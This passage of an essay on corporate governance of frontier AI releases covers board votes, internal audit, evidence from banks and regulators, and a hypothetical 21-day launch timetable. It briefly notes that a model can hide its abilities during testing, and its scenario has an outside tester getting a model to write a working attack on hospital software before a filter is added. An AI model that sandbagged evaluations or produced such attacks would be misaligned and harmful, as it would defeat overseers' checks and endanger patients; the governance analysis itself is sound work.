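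When a board's role is to approve the policy, directors have to predict which dangers will matter, and managers have to interpret the rules when a launch is at stake, as OpenAI's managers did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A policy can also describe the release decision well without giving the board any part in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for its go/no-go procedure, under which executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. It gives the same developer 0% for a management risk committee, because the developer's framework doesn't mention one.

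Most developers should combine the four. The board would approve the framework and any change to it, and vote on models that reach or may reach the highest threshold. It should also vote before the company publishes the weights of a powerful model, since nobody can take them back. A committee would review other major models and could delay them, and managers would send notice of the rest.

### Who checks the managers' evidence?

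All four arrangements work badly if the people planning the launch write everything the board reads. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an internal audit team, which banks and large listed companies already use. The team works inside the company but reports to the board rather than to senior management. When a chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous a model is, the head of audit tells it how far to trust the methods behind that assessment.

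At an AI developer, auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested for, or for researchers who had evaluated their own model too leniently. They could sit in on meetings to see whether staff took the safety framework seriously or treated it as a formality. If a manager threatened to fire anyone who objected to a launch, an engineer could tell the auditors, who could inform the directors without making sensitive details public.

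Schuett admits that audits add friction and might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months. Few people know both AI and auditing. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, but this is harder if the board itself sets the head of audit's pay and decides whether to dismiss them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. Governance audits cost the least and disrupt launches least, but they can approve procedures that nobody follows. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched until hackers exploited them. To check whether procedures are followed, an auditor could trace a past launch from the raw test results to the final decision.

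Developers are reluctant to show outsiders their most sensitive files, so Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The head of audit can keep the most dangerous material inside the company and still get an independent opinion on much of the rest.

Neither kind of reviewer works fast enough for a typical launch. Even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. If a board has three weeks to decide on a launch and wants independent evidence, it has to commission the review before those three weeks begin and have the reviewers examine the company's testing methods instead of one finished model.

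Directors also need to know how much the reviewers saw. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of that (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves credit for starting voluntarily.

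### Evidence from other industries

The most useful evidence comes from banking. In a 2013 study, the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during the crisis. In 2012, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive gave shareholders better returns in the crisis.

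Both studies support reporting lines that bypass the chief executive, but neither proves that such reporting lines caused the better results. A cautious bank may appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid bad loans for other reasons. Shareholders' returns are also a poor measure of harm to the public.

Schuett cites research that associates internal audit with better fraud prevention, stronger controls and higher financial performance. But it is harder to audit a model that can hide its abilities during a test than to detect fraud, which usually leaves records that auditors know how to read.

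Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that the US Food and Drug Administration approved many drugs just before its review deadlines, and that those drugs had more safety problems once they were on sale. They suspected that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of deliberation. Regulators made those decisions, but a fixed launch date could put a company's board under similar pressure.

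Boeing's board already had a committee for aircraft safety in 2024, when a panel blew off one of the company's planes because workers had not put its bolts back. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but this one shows that even a diligent committee can't guarantee that workers will do their jobs correctly.

The evidence is thinnest for the harms that matter most at an AI developer. Banks fail often enough for economists to compare them, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would be so rare that ten years without one at a company with a strong safety committee would be weak evidence that the committee had helped.

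### A 21-day timetable

In a hypothetical case, a public benefit corporation wants to release a model that has reached the highest threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. The company's rules require a committee of five directors to approve the launch.

| Day | Managers and staff | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Announce the planned date, the expected dangers and the tests still to run | Agrees with managers which results will stop the launch |
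| 4 | Freeze the model; any later change means new tests | |
| 9 | Send test results and a draft of the public transparency report; the head of audit adds two pages on how reliable the tests are | Starts reading |
| 11 | | Holds a 90-minute call and sends its questions |
| 14 | Answer in writing; safety staff who disagree write to the committee directly | |
| 16 | Present the case for launching | Meets for three hours, partly without the chief executive |
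| 18 | | Votes to approve, approve with conditions or delay |
| 21 | Launch the model | |
| 35 | Report misuse, failures and near misses | Decides whether to tighten or withdraw access |

On day 1 the committee and the managers agree to stop the release if a required test is unfinished, a tester gets the model to write a working attack on hospital software within 40 hours, the head of safety objects in writing, or the model is involved in a security incident that nobody can explain. They settle this early because people find it much easier to explain away a bad result once they have seen it.

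The directors should ask about the risks of the release and do not need to ask how the model works. What was the worst thing testers got it to do, and how long did that take them? Which tests did the staff skip, and why? Did anyone recommend waiting? If the safeguards fail overnight, who will notice, and can that person switch the model off? The committee puts some of these questions to the head of safety and an outside tester without the chief executive in the room.

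The minutes can summarize the discussion rather than transcribe it. A guide for directors on the legal site Mondaq advises boards to record the general nature of directors' questions, the advisers who attended and any action the board ordered. If directors decide not to act on a warning, they should record their reasons and how far they investigated it. A useful entry might record that two members asked why testers had stopped after 40 hours, that the head of safety said longer tests rarely found more, and that the committee asked to see the data. The minutes should also record why any member voted against the launch.

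The committee approves the launch on day 18. On day 19 an outside tester gets the model to write a working attack in six hours.

The committee had approved the release on the condition that no such result appeared, so the approval lapses. The head of safety phones the committee's chair that day without asking the chief executive first. By day 21 engineers have written a filter that blocks the tester's trick, and the chief executive wants to launch that afternoon. The committee should refuse, because the filter may not stop a slightly different trick and nobody has had time to test one.

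Testers spend the next five days attacking the new filter and fail to get past it. The committee meets by phone on day 27 and approves the release, and the model launches on day 28. The members should hold a meeting instead of approving by email, because a discussion gives them another chance to ask questions and Section 141(f) lets them act without a meeting only if they all consent.

If a six-week delay costs $400 million, as in the earlier example, this one-week delay costs about $67 million. The committee could reduce the loss by letting 20 vetted security firms use the model from day 21 under close monitoring, if the framework allows it. Under California's law, the company would first have to correct its transparency report to include the new result.

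If testers had broken the new filter too, the committee should have cancelled the release date without setting another. A new deadline a week later would have put the engineers, testers and directors under the same pressure.

### Objections to a board vote

Part-time directors may not be able to judge a frontier model. Most could not run its tests, and three weeks gives them little time to learn. Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, responds, citing Matera, that Delaware's oversight standard is "procedural, not technical".

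Meson writes about companies that adopt AI tools. His answer is very useful to a bank that buys software to screen job applicants, but less useful to a board whose company builds the model and has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Any careful director can still spot many pre-launch failures, such as a missing review, a tester who had two days instead of ten, or a researcher afraid to object. But a director needs technical knowledge to notice that a test measured the wrong thing. A committee should have at least two members who can do that, since the others will tend to defer to a lone expert. It also needs some staff who work only for it.

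The opposite objection is that a board that approves every launch has taken over management. The law allows this, because directors may manage a company as well as oversee its managers. Voting on a launch also adds little to their legal risk, since the business judgment rule protects informed decisions made in good faith.

The stronger objection is practical. Directors who have approved a launch may be slower to admit later that it was a mistake, and managers may take less care if they expect the board to catch their errors. Requiring a board vote only above a risk threshold keeps the number of votes down. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, or three to four a year. OpenAI moved faster in 2026, with wide releases of GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September, but even six votes a year would leave nearly all of the company's decisions to its managers.

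Before voting on each of these launches, the committee can also require the chief executive to recommend it in writing and accept responsibility for the recommendation. If the model then causes harm, the chief executive cannot claim that the decision was the committee's alone.
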